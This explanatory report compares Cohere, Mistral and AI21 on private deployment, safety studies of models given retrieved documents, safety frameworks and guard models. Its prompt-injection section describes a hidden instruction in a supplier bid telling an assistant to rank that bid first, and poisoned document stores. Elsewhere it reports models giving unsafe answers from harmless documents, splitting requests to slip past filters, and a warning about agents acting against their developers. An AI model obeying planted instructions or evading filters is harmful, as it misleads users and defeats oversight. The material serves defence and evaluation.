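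A recent dispute over Anthropic's data retention shows how much large buyers care about private deployment. From June 2026, Anthropic required customers of its most capable models to let it keep prompts and answers for 30 days, even if they previously had zero retention. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026), Anthropic argued that the most sophisticated misuse is spread over many tasks, sessions and accounts, so checking each request and then deleting it misses the pattern. For example, requests made with a stolen password look ordinary one at a time. Regulated firms accepted the argument but still could not use the models, because letting another company hold their data required new contracts and notices to their own customers.

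Anthropic responded by leaving the logs with the customer. Metz reported in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* (Bloomberg, November 2026) that customers store 30 days of data in their own cloud accounts and hold the encryption keys. Anthropic's software periodically scans the data and alerts both the customer and Anthropic, but Anthropic cannot open the data behind an alert.

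Cohere and Mistral could offer something similar, even on an isolated network, if the alerts went only to the customer. Such a system would catch a rogue employee or a stolen password, but not a customer who intends misuse. The lack of one matters more for more dangerous models, and Anthropic imposed its rule only on its most capable models.

### Documents can make a model less safe

Privacy settings control who can see the documents, but the documents also affect which requests the model refuses. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, tested this at Bloomberg with 5,592 harmful questions in 16 categories, from malware to unlicensed legal advice. Eleven models answered each question first without documents, then with the five best-matching paragraphs from English Wikipedia and an instruction to use only those paragraphs. Another model, Llama Guard 2, classified each answer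 as safe or unsafe.

Eight of the eleven models gave many more unsafe answers when they had documents. Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, went from 0.3 to 9.2 per cent. The obvious explanation is that Wikipedia supplied the harmful information, but two model judges found harmful content in only 5.3 per cent of the sets of paragraphs. Most models also became less safe with the remaining, apparently safe sets:

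| Model | Unsafe answers, no documents | Unsafe answers, safe documents | Unsafe answers, at least one unsafe document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Gemma 7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 8.7% | 19.9% | 60.3% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |

The last column partly reflects the choice of questions, since the unsafe paragraphs turned up mostly for questions about malware. Gemma's good result is misleading because the model was often bad at the task. It also declined 22.2 per cent of harmless questions whose answers were in its documents.

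An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers that models gave when supplied with safe documents. Sometimes the model turned harmless information to a harmful use. One model, given a passage about police using GPS trackers to follow cars, gave advice on evading the police. In other cases the model ignored the instruction to use only the documents and added harmful material from its training. The researchers suspect that safety training mostly teaches models to refuse questions asked without documents, and that models treat a request to summarise sources as a different, harmless task. They did not test this explanation. They found that a single document could change a model's behaviour, and that more documents usually made it worse.

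The effect of safe documents is probably smaller than these figures suggest. The researchers counted a paragraph as unsafe only if both judges flagged it, so some doubtful paragraphs ended up in the safe group. An and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the "harmful" questions are appropriate in certain workplaces, such as legal questions put to a legal assistant.

In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) controlled the documents more tightly. They used a language model to help write harmful questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia, and tested five small open models on 346 of them. They tested each model with no documents, with documents containing the answer, with documents on the same subject that lacked the answer, and with random harmless documents. Three automatic judges voted on whether each response was unsafe.

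All five models were least safe when the documents contained the answer. Mistral's Ministral 3 8B correctly answered 26.0 per cent of the harmful questions without documents and 90.7 per cent when the documents contained the answer. Documents on the same subject without the answer had much less effect. Three of the models, including Ministral, gave unsafe responses at about the same rate as without documents or a lower one, and a fourth gave slightly more. Only Qwen 2.5 7B remained much less safe. One of its responses stated that the documents did not contain the requested method, then supplied one from memory. Random documents produced the safest responses, but often because the model reported that it couldn't find the information rather than refusing to help.

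In both studies, a model's safety without documents did not reliably predict its safety with them. Qwen was the third safest of the five models without documents and the least safe when the answer was supplied. A bank's files may well contain such answers. For example, its fraud department needs a manual on how criminals get past identity checks, and the assistant could accurately summarise it for an employee who should not see it. The bank should therefore limit each employee's searches to files that employee is already allowed to open.

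Neither study included a model from Cohere or AI21, and An and colleagues note that they left out Command R, which Cohere trained for this kind of work. They also tested models without the filters that a finished product may have. The results are a good reason to ask a vendor for safety tests with documents in the input, but they don't predict how its current product would perform.

### Planted instructions and false documents

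The documents in these studies were ordinary, but an outsider can also write a document to influence the model. In indirect prompt injection, text hidden in a document or web page works as an instruction to the model. For example, the bank's assistant might compare bids from suppliers, one of which contains an instruction, invisible on the printed page, to rank that bid first. A language model receives its instructions, the question and the documents as one sequence of text. Developers label the parts and train models to treat documents only as information, but this learned behavior sometimes fails.

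In a poisoned document store, the planted text is false information. If someone adds a forged travel policy with a €300 cap, the assistant may repeat the figure and cite the forgery. The answer would pass every citation test described so far, because the cited passage supports the claim and the model did take the claim from it.

Private deployment does little to prevent either attack, because bids, invoices and job applications come from outside wherever the model runs. It can limit the damage, since an assistant on an isolated network cannot send confidential files to an outsider. The bank's usual protection is an employee who reads the answer and may notice something odd.

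That protection weakens when the assistant can act through tools. An agent built on Cohere's North or Mistral's platform might read an invoice, update the supplier's record and prepare the payment. A planted instruction could make the agent use whatever permissions it has to change a record before anyone reads its output. Each tool also returns text that the model reads, which gives attackers more places to plant instructions.

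Cohere's list of deployment risks includes prompt injection and "excessive agency", meaning that a system has more power to act than its task needs. Its documented defences include filters for injected instructions, blocklists of forbidden text, human review, threat monitoring and barriers against unintended network connections. Cohere does not say which defences address which risks, and it says that some defences depend on the type of deployment. A private customer therefore cannot tell from the framework which filters will run on its own servers or who will do the human review.

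Mistral's terms for self-hosted products make the customer responsible for any outside service it connects, including servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to tools and data. The terms do not describe a defence. Mistral also sells moderation, which sorts text by type of harmful content. Catching planted instructions is a separate task, because a polite request to rank one bid first contains nothing violent or hateful.

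Filters help, but an attacker can keep trying. If a filter catches 99 per cent of planted instructions and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. The bank shouldn't rely on a filter alone where a mistake could lose it a lot of money. It can let the agent read supplier records but not change them, require a person to approve payments, and restrict who may add documents to the store. These old-fashioned controls work even when the model follows a planted instruction.

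### Questions for the vendor

| Question | Answer that should cause concern |
|---|---|
| Who administers the servers and can read our prompts, passages and logs? | "It runs in a private cloud," with no administrator named |
| Does zero retention cover document libraries, agents and uploaded files? | "It covers your account," with no list of exclusions |
| What do you still receive from a private installation? | "Nothing," when the contract allows usage data or audits |
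| Will you tell us before our data moves to another country? | "We announce new subcontractors" |
| Who watches for misuse, and with what software? | "That is the customer's responsibility," with no tools supplied |
| How safe is the model when it has documents in its input? | Test results for the model without documents |
| Which injection filters will run on our own servers? | A description of the filters on the vendor's platform |
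| What can the agent do without a person's approval? | "Anything the user can do" |

The bank should get the answers written into the contract, because vendors can change their web pages. It can also check some of them itself. Its network team can record any traffic leaving an installation that is supposed to send nothing out, and its testers can put a harmless instruction in a dummy document to see whether the assistant follows it.

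## What the three companies do about misuse and catastrophic risk

A vendor can do little about how people use a model once it runs on a customer's isolated server or people have downloaded its weights, so the vendor has to do most of its work against serious misuse before release. It can test the model for dangerous abilities, decide whether to release it, train it to refuse harmful requests, and supply filters for customers to run. Cohere has explained publicly how it decides on a release. Mistral has published a capable filter but apparently no comparable account of its release decisions, and AI21 Labs has made fewer public commitments than either.

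### What companies promised in Seoul

On 21 May 2024, at the opening of an AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Cohere and Mistral signed, as did OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Each company promised to publish a frontier safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. A framework is a policy on how the company assesses the risk of severe harm and what it will do if that risk reaches set thresholds.

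In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless they reduced it, to explain how they chose those thresholds, and to give specific examples. They would assess each model before release and monitor how close it came to a threshold. If they could not keep the risk below the thresholds, they would not develop or release the model at all. The full text is in AGORA's database of AI policy documents.

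The commitments are voluntary and include no penalty for breaking them. They cover only "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. A company behind the leaders could argue that none of its models qualify. Cohere would find this hard to argue, because the title of its framework includes the words "Frontier Model".

AI21 was not among the 16 original signatories. The British government extended the list on 7 February 2025, and MLex (2025) identified the additions as Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI. The governments may never have asked AI21 to sign, so its absence doesn't mean that it refused.

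### Cohere's framework

Cohere published its Secure AI Frontier Model Framework on 11 February 2025, during the week of the Paris summit. In the announcement, Cohere (2025) linked it to the Seoul commitments but added that the company was not focused on "speculative risks". The framework covers malicious use of the models and harm from ordinary use, and rates four examples:

| Harm | Cohere's example | Likelihood in a company | Severity |
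|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | A model summarises CVs for hiring managers | High | High |
| Insecure code | A model writes code for developers who manage company data | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| Child sexual abuse material | A user asks a writing assistant for such stories | Low | Very high |
| Malware | A user asks for code that could spread malware | Low | High to very high |

The two "low" ratings depend on an employer's controls, and Cohere acknowledges that the same models would have a different risk profile in a consumer chatbot. A person can download Command A+ and run it at home without those controls, so the ratings don't measure the risk from the public copies.

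Biological weapons and loss of control are missing from the table. Cohere discusses them briefly in its chapter on assurance, meaning the tests that give confidence in its safeguards. Other developers set thresholds for abilities such as autonomous research or help with biological attacks, but Cohere objects that the studies behind these thresholds often lack clear threat models and well-developed methods. It argues that research on biological risk covers access to information but leaves out the other steps that lead to harm, and doesn't systematically compare language models with other sources such as the internet. Cohere therefore limits its own assurance to risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today".

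The objection is reasonable. A model that reproduces a textbook page adds little danger if people can find the same page with a search engine, and someone who knows the theory still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill. The useful measure is uplift, the difference between what people achieve with the model and what they achieve without it. If 10 per cent of novices complete a laboratory procedure using the internet alone and 12 per cent complete it using the internet and a model, the uplift is two percentage points, even if the model's answers look alarming.

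Cohere treats weak evidence about a risk as a reason to leave it out of its release tests, but weak evidence is only a reason for uncertainty. Other developers responded by improving the tests. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a review by METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, quotes OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical risk, which counts a model's help to novices only if it goes beyond what they could do with the tools available in 2021. This is close to the comparison Cohere wanted. The review also cites trials at Anthropic that measured how much models helped novices, and OpenAI's conclusion that its Deep Research system, before safeguards, was close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats.

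These are developers' assessments of their own models, which were probably stronger than Cohere's, so they don't prove that Command A+ is dangerous. But they weaken the claim that nobody can measure the risk, and a risk that other companies already measure should fall within Cohere's own limit of "known, measurable, or observable".

### Comparing each model with the last

Cohere's "bright line" for considering a model ready for release is that tests find no significant regressions from its "previously launched model versions". The department that builds the models runs the final evaluation, and the chief executive has delegated the final decision on release to the chief scientist. Outside firms test the security of the software containers before major releases, and outside groups sometimes join the red teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

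The rule suits the way Cohere builds models, because a comparison with the previous model should catch any refusals lost when staff average the specialist versions. Cohere can also add to the set of tests. In one exercise, its red team checked whether a model still followed its safety instructions when the wording changed, and Cohere turned the data into a test that it ran on later models.

The comparison can miss a danger that comes from greater ability. Suppose the old and new models both comply with 5 per cent of requests for help with a cyberattack, but only 1 per cent of the old model's answers would work, compared with 20 per cent of the new model's. For every 10,000 requests, working answers rise from 5 to 100. The new model still passes because the refusal rate has not changed, and its better coding may even count as an improvement.

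A series of small declines can also get through. Suppose each model faces 1,000 harmful requests and the current one refuses 95 per cent. By chance alone, the measured rates of two equally good models can differ by up to about

1.96 × √(2 × 0.95 × 0.05 / 1000) = 0.019,

or 1.9 percentage points. If every new model really refuses one point fewer than the last, the test will probably miss each single drop. After five releases the model would answer 10 per cent of the harmful requests instead of 5. Comparing each model with a fixed reference, as well as with its immediate predecessor, would expose the slide. Cohere's wording refers to earlier versions in the plural, so it may already do this, but it doesn't define "significant".

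The rule also cannot work when a model has no predecessor to compare with, as with the first agent that can make payments, or when nobody runs the relevant test. METR lists the threats covered by Cohere's policy as malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outcomes and insecure code. A large jump in a model's knowledge of pathogens would not show up in tests for those threats.

The best argument for the rule is that Cohere can apply it by comparing two sets of scores, without first settling how likely a pandemic is. Absolute thresholds are often vaguer. In a study of safety frameworks discussed below, Stelling, Murray and colleagues found that developers commonly used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. A company may prevent more harm by following a modest rule than by adopting an ambitious one that it can interpret freely.

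Another argument is that if Cohere's models trail those of larger companies, criminals gain little from them that they couldn't get elsewhere. This was a reasonable view for a small developer in 2025, but it assumes that Cohere stays behind and that the better models are equally easy to misuse. Larger companies can block an account, whereas someone who has downloaded Command A+ can train away its refusals.

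Cohere's rule that a new model must be no worse than the last one is reassuring only if the last model was acceptable, and somebody has to judge that in absolute terms at least once. Cohere could keep the rule and add a few tests of dangerous abilities, with a closer review of any model that does much better on them than its predecessor. That would cost far less than the programmes at OpenAI or Anthropic.

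Cohere labelled the document version 1.0 and promised to update it. METR's December 2025 review still listed the same harms as that version. Customers should ask Cohere for the current text, especially because the merger with Aleph Alpha will bring in a new chief research officer and may change who approves releases.

### Why Cohere scored lowest

Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). They took most of the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, with 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the 12 would have scored 51 per cent.

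The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the process. To score highly on analysis, a company must state the maximum risk it accepts as a probability and a severity of harm. It must also pair indicators of risk with indicators of how well its safeguards work. For example, if a model can guide a novice through a dangerous procedure, its safeguards must block a stated share of requests for that help. If the company cannot meet the safeguard requirement, it should stop development or release until it can.

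Cohere's release rule is a different kind of policy, so its low score is unsurprising. METR's review helps to locate the gaps. It looked for nine elements in the same 12 companies' policies:

| Element | Policies with it (of 12) | In Cohere's? |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 | No |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Yes |
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 | Yes |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | No |
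| Conditions for halting development | 8 | No |
| Tests that draw out a model's full abilities | 7 | No |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 | No |
| Accountability | 12 | Yes |
| A policy for updates | 12 | Yes |

Cohere has four of the nine elements METR looks for, the fewest of any company. Nvidia and the Korean company Naver have five each. METR's marking seems a little harsh in places, since Cohere evaluates every model before launch and says it fixes regressions before release. METR presumably excluded these practices because they don't concern severe capabilities. The elements Cohere lacks are also the ones closest to the Seoul promises. It published a framework on time, but left out much of what the signatories had promised, including thresholds for intolerable risk and conditions under which it would abandon a model.

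Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they scored documents, which may not match what companies do. Cohere could run excellent tests that it never mentions, and another company could ignore the commitments in a good document. They also acknowledge that their scoring involved subjective judgement and recorded only whether a commitment was present, not its quality. They add that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

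SaferAI based its criteria on its own earlier proposal for managing AI risk, so companies that follow another approach start at a disadvantage. *The EU Code of Practice* (Campos, 2025) says that SaferAI also co-wrote one of the frameworks it scored, that of the Abu Dhabi company G42. Campos founded SaferAI and is one of the study's six researchers. This probably does not explain why Cohere ranked last, because METR found the same gaps using a separate list of elements. The difference between 8 and 18 per cent is less certain because it depends on the weights.

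The ranking can also mislead a buyer comparing vendors, because it includes only companies that have published a framework. Cohere's 8 per cent places it below 11 others, but companies with no framework, including Mistral, get no score and so avoid a low ranking.

### Mistral and AI21 Labs

Mistral is the only European company among the 20 signatories of the Seoul commitments, and the deadline for publishing its safety framework was a summit in Paris, where it is based. METR's early list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, named Mistral among the signatories that had not yet published one. Nvidia had not published one either, but later did. Mistral was still absent from METR's review in December 2025 and does not appear to have published a framework since.

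Mistral could argue that the commitments don't apply to it because its models don't match the most advanced ones, and on a strict reading of the text it may be right. But it signed as a developer of frontier AI, and its chief scientist expects general or even superhuman AI very soon. That expectation gives the company good reason to decide now what it would do with a dangerous model.

The missing framework means that outsiders cannot tell which test result would stop a release, though it is not evidence that Mistral skips safety tests. The gap is more serious for Mistral than for a vendor such as OpenAI, which can add a filter or withdraw a hosted model after launch. Mistral has to make the right decision before it publishes the weights. A regulator or large customer should ask which dangerous abilities Mistral tests for and what result would make it withhold the weights.

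In 2025 Enkrypt AI reported that Mistral's Pixtral models produced dangerous content far more readily than leading rivals did. Enkrypt sells AI security products, so it has a commercial interest in such findings. Mistral said it would examine the results.

AI21 is on neither of METR's lists. It has published a code of conduct that describes how it wants its models to behave, for example that they should respect privacy or avoid hateful content. A frontier safety framework would instead describe what the company will do if a model turns out to be capable of serious harm.

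AI21's lack of a framework matters less than Mistral's, because AI21's small size and record make a catastrophic release unlikely. Its new lab-as-a-service business raises a more immediate problem, because further training can unintentionally weaken a model's refusals. The original developer's safety tests apply to the model before AI21 changed it. Customers should ask AI21 to run the same safety tests before and after its training and share both sets of results.

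### The European code of practice

Cohere and Mistral have also signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary set of rules that helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act. Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that Mistral was among the first 26 companies to sign. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) also lists Cohere, but not AI21.

The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The Commission names xAI as the one company that signed only the safety chapter, so Cohere and Mistral presumably signed all three. Signing the safety chapter is a limited commitment on catastrophic risk because the chapter is relevant only to providers of models with "systemic risk", a legal category for the most advanced models. Under the Act, a model is presumed to be in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing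 operations.

Mistral's legal site classifies Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, as a "General Purpose AI Model", with no reference to systemic risk. If Mistral is using the Act's categories, it believes the systemic-risk duties don't cover this model. Its signature would then commit it to the documentation and copyright rules now, and to the safety rules only when it builds a larger model.

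Those safety rules are much more demanding than anything Cohere or Mistral has published. The chapter's opening commitment requires signatories to adopt a "state-of-the-art Safety and Security Framework" (quoted in METR, 2025). The Code also requires them to define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. Cohere's comparison with earlier models doesn't define any such tiers, so Cohere would need to write a new framework before releasing a model in this category.

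European buyers may not see any framework Mistral prepares. Stelling and colleagues note that signatories supply their frameworks to the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for general-purpose models, so the regulator could have a copy while customers do not. A contract can address this by requiring the vendor to tell the customer when a model enters the systemic-risk category and to share at least a summary of its framework.

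### Settings and filters

The companies offer customers adjustable controls for everyday misuse. In the "strict" mode of Cohere's Safety Modes, the model should avoid profanity, explicit content and violence, which suits an assistant for a large workforce. In "contextual" mode, it can discuss a massacre with a journalist or history teacher. Cohere tests whether its models follow the chosen mode.

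Cohere also tries to reduce over-refusal, in which a model declines a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Cohere treats this as a possible harm in itself, and gives the example of a model that refuses more often to summarise CVs that are not in English. This matters because many safety scores ignore over-refusal, so a model that refused everything would look perfectly safe. But Safety Modes mainly control what is suitable for a workplace, and don't address whether a polite, well-sourced answer would help someone attack a power grid.

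Mistral puts more of its effort into guard models, separate models that check inputs or outputs against a content policy. *Mistral launches customizable content moderation API* (Gülen, 2024) reported on a service that already checked text for Le Chat, Mistral's assistant. According to Blockchain News' *Mistral AI Unveils New Moderation API to Enhance Content Safety*, the service sorts text into nine categories and can assess a message alone or within a conversation.

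Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* quotes terms under which Mistral may train on data that its automated moderation flags, so a confidential document flagged by mistake could end up in Mistral's training data. Hospitals and police forces would face more false alarms than most customers, because their ordinary files contain injuries, drugs and crimes.

On 4 August 2026 Mistral released Shieldstral, a guard model that lets customers write their own policies. A model with fixed categories gives everyone the same verdict, even though a description of a software attack may be normal for a security team and alarming on a mental health forum. Shieldstral's customers write the policy as a yes-or-no question, such as "Does this text promote physical violence?", and send it with the text or image and an instruction on how strict to be. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) says the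 model runs on a single graphics processor with 16 gigabytes of memory. It is available under the Apache 2.0 licence.

Shieldstral doesn't write out a reply. It computes one number for the word "yes" and one for "no", and converts them into a score:

s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

If z_yes is 2 and z_no is 1, the score is 0.73. By default, a score above 0.5 counts as a violation. A bank could lower the cut-off for questions about weapons, where a missed violation is worse than a false alarm, and raise it for profanity.

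Most of the work went into the training data, according to Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*. The team at Mistral converted public collections with different labels into one question-and-answer format, producing about 54 million examples. To teach the model fine distinctions, they had a language model rewrite harmless text so that it broke one policy but not a similar one. One example urges somebody to set a house on fire while the people inside are asleep. The right answer is "yes" to a question about physical violence and "no" to a question about a similar category, whereas a model that had only learned to recognise unpleasant text would answer "yes" to both.

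The team reported these average F1 scores, on which a perfect filter would reach 100 per cent:

| Test | Shieldstral (3 billion parameters) | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful text | 84.9% | 84.9% (OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard, 20 billion) |
| Images, with or without text | 83.8% | 77.6% (OmniGuard, 7 billion) |
| Unfamiliar policies | 91.3% | 94.1% (GPT-OSS-Safeguard) |

These are strong results for such a small model. But Mistral overstated them when it claimed in its announcement that the model matches or beats open guard models up to seven times larger on all these kinds of test. GPT-OSS-Safeguard, which is almost seven times larger, did better on unfamiliar policies, though it is slower because it reasons in writing before it answers. Mistral built the third test itself using language models, but with different categories and models from those it used for the training data.

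An F1 score doesn't separate a filter's missed violations from its false alarms. On a validation set of custom policies, Shieldstral caught 85.7 per cent of the violations, missing about one in seven, and 92.0 per cent of its alarms were correct. That makes it useful for keeping abuse out of a company chat, but a poor final safeguard against somebody who will try ten versions of a request.

Shieldstral's training data included a category for indiscriminate weapons, and one of the test categories was weapons of mass destruction, so a customer can use Shieldstral to check text for both. This doesn't test whether a model could help someone build such a weapon. Shieldstral classifies the text it is given, so someone could divide a dangerous project into questions that each look like chemistry homework, and the filter might pass them all.

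Shieldstral fits private deployment well, because customers run it themselves and no text has to leave their network. Mistral's *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral* confirms that there is no hosted version, so customers of Mistral's online service who want custom policies must set up a second system. Each question needs its own pass through the model, so a customer with 20 policies will either run 20 passes or combine some policies into broader questions that are easier to get wrong.

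Customers who use grounded generation also have to decide what to check. Checking the whole input may be less reliable, because it can contain 20 retrieved passages and Mistral says it is still working on Shieldstral's performance with longer documents. Checking only the question would miss the cases An and colleagues found, in which harmless-looking documents can lead a model to give unsafe answers. The better choice is to check the finished answer before the user sees it and to check each passage separately as it enters the document store.

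## Why these companies spend on reliability

Cohere, AI21 and Mistral have put years of work into citations, rerankers, answer checking and private installations, and far less into alignment research or tests for catastrophic risk. These two facts may have different explanations. Demand for accurate answers, for example, would explain the work on accuracy but not the limited work on alignment.

### What customers pay for

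Business buyers complain about AI errors. In McKinsey's survey of almost 2,000 people for *The state of AI in 2025*, nearly a third said inaccurate AI output had already caused trouble for their organisation. But these firms may not be willing to pay more to avoid such errors.

AI21's sales are a better test of what firms will pay for. In May 2026 Globes estimated that sales of Maestro, which manages and checks other models, had risen from a few million dollars to between 30 and 40 million in under a year. AI21's own language models sold poorly. Customers seemed willing to pay to supervise a model they had already chosen, but not to switch to a less familiar one that AI21 advertised as more accurate. Despite Maestro's growth, AI21 cut 110 jobs that month.

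Firms also have to pay for some of the errors their AI makes. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount afterwards. The airline's policy, on a page linked in the chatbot's answer, did not allow this. Air Canada refused the refund and argued before a tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) the tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

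A link to the correct policy did not protect Air Canada, because the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should check one part of the airline's website against another. That matters to anyone buying a system that cites its sources. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot probably wasn't a language model, since it answered Moffatt before ChatGPT was available.

Later errors cost more. In May 2025, in *Lacey v. State Farm*, a special master in California ordered two law firms to pay about $31,000 over a brief with false citations. The lawyer who prepared the brief's outline had used Google Gemini and two tools from Thomson Reuters, whose legal research products had done badly in the Stanford test. In October 2025, Deloitte Australia agreed to refund part of its fee for a A$440,000 government report after an academic found invented references and an invented quotation from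 a court judgment in it.

Damages the size of Moffatt's would not justify much spending. Suppose the bank lets customers use its assistant, which answers 400 questions a day and gets 3 per cent wrong, and one error in a thousand leads to an award of C$812. The assistant would make 4,380 errors a year, and the bank would pay about C$3,600 for about four of them. Refunds, lost contracts and embarrassment probably worry firms more. In all three cases the firm that used the AI paid, rather than the developer. Liability therefore affects Cohere and Mistral mainly through customers who demand fewer errors or ask for protection in their contracts.

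Many customers seem to want control at least as much as accuracy. BetaKit's *Cohere sees “huge” inbound after the US blocks Anthropic’s latest models* reports that after the American government's June 2026 order against Anthropic's models, Cohere's chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, described a "huge number of inbounds" from businesses and a large number from governments. These were enquiries, not contracts, and the claim comes from Cohere itself. But the order had nothing to do with the accuracy of anyone's answers, so the enquiries are evidence of demand for private deployment rather than better citations.

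Customer demand is a weaker explanation for the lack of alignment research. Most victims of a catastrophe would not be the vendor's customers, so a bank has little reason to pay its AI vendor to make an epidemic less likely. But demand cannot be the whole explanation, because Anthropic also depends on business contracts and does alignment research.

### Whether business sales crowd out alignment research

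Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses and also runs one of the best-known alignment research programmes. It ranked first in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which reviewers grade large developers on their safety practices. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Anthropic received only a C+, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. Mistral, xAI and DeepSeek received failing grades, and Mistral ranked last.

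The Future of Life Institute campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI and in 2023 called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, so its grades reflect its own view of what matters. They are still useful here, because the question is which companies do the kind of work the institute values. Of the three companies that failed, only Mistral centres its business on corporate contracts. xAI is best known for a consumer chatbot, and DeepSeek for models that it gives away. The sample is tiny, but nothing in it suggests that selling to businesses lowers a company's grade.

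Anthropic is an imperfect comparison, because its founders left OpenAI with safety as a stated purpose and business sales later paid for the research. Its example shows that a company can combine safety research with business sales, but not that alignment research will begin at a company whose founders never planned it. Anthropic is also much larger than Cohere, AI21 Labs and Mistral AI, so it can pay for research that takes years to produce results.

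Commercial pressure affects safety work, as when regulated customers led Anthropic to change its data retention rule. Axios reported that the world's largest developers had weakened key safety commitments while their models grew more powerful. Competition between developers would also lead a company that sold only to consumers to weaken its commitments, so this may not be evidence that sales crowd out safety.

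The three companies have also had room for research alongside sales, though they mostly chose topics related to their products. AI21 published an influential retrieval method and an early benchmark for factual accuracy. Cohere's research arm, Cohere Labs, develops the Aya family of multilingual models and awards research grants. Some of its work is close to alignment. In *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (2024), Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues trained models to avoid harmful answers in several languages, including harms specific to one culture. This work concerns present models and does not address loss of control, but it goes well beyond fixing a customer's search results.

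### Money and staff

None of the three appears to publish how many people it has working on alignment, so outsiders can only compare total staff and funding. A shortage of staff or money is most plausible at AI21. Globes estimated that it had raised about $400 million in total, and contrasted its cautious fundraising with that of Mistral and Cohere. AI21 never raised the billions needed for its own data centres, and it advertised its models as a way to do more with less. It has about 70 employees left, so a team of ten alignment researchers would be one in seven of them.

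Mistral can't make the same argument after raising €3 billion. If an alignment researcher costs €500,000 a year, including computing, ten would cost €5 million a year, or about 0.17 per cent of the round. Some useful studies, such as the citation experiments on small open models, need little money. Cohere, with more than 800 staff and its own funding round under way, could also afford such a team.

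Both companies could reply that they have less money than their rivals. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said in a September interview that the company needed the new capital to train "bigger and more powerful models" (Constantin, 2026, *'A cover for the negligence'*). A company that thinks it will disappear unless it catches up may treat every other expense as a luxury. But 0.17 per cent of a funding round would not decide whether Mistral catches up, so a lack of money explains having a small alignment team much better than having none.

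A framework costs less than research, and Magic is a good test of whether small companies can afford one. Magic, a San Francisco developer of coding models, had roughly two dozen employees when it published its *AGI Readiness Policy* in July 2024. Under the policy, if a model scores above 50 per cent on LiveCodeBench, a public programming test, Magic will put a full system of tests for dangerous capabilities in place before developing the model much further or releasing it. The policy covers risks including cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that copy themselves without human control.

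When Magic published its policy, AI21 had several times as many people. But Magic had raised $465 million by the end of August 2024, close to Globes' figure for AI21, so its example is better evidence of what a company can do with a small staff than with little money. Publishing the policy does not prove that Magic ran the tests it promised. It is strong evidence, though, that a company with very few people can decide in advance what would make it stop, which Mistral has not done publicly.

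### What the leaders say about the risk

Mensch has often dismissed talk of catastrophe, and his reasons have changed over time. In 2024 he told the New York Times that "the whole AGI rhetoric is about creating God" and that as an atheist he didn't believe in it, according to Al-Sibai's *Mistral CEO Says AI Companies Are Trying to Build God*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He still took the technology seriously, predicting in the same interview that AI would force many workers to retrain within about two years.

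In February 2026, during an AI summit in New Delhi, he told French media that warnings of catastrophe were mainly a calculated diversion, according to the Greek newspaper Ta Nea. He called the extreme risks science fiction and said the real danger was AI's influence on how people think and vote. He added that the companies warning about existential risk controlled the tools for that influence.

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay asking developers to slow down, though not halt, to allow more time for testing. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he proposed that each leading developer give outside evaluators employee-like access, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments then seek wider international coordination.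 He warned that within six to twelve months, powerful agents acting against their developers' intentions could build lasting networks of hijacked computers.

Mensch replied "Don't pace", according to TecnoAndroid, a small Italian technology site. The same article mentions a power cut in June that may be a garbled account of the American order against Anthropic's models, so his exact words are uncertain, but the sentiment is not. On 29 September Mensch told CNBC that the American safety debate had been "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors", and Constantin reported that Mistral had no plans to slow down. Mensch also said that agents with many tools can do things nobody expects, and that Mistral gives its customers systems to monitor them.

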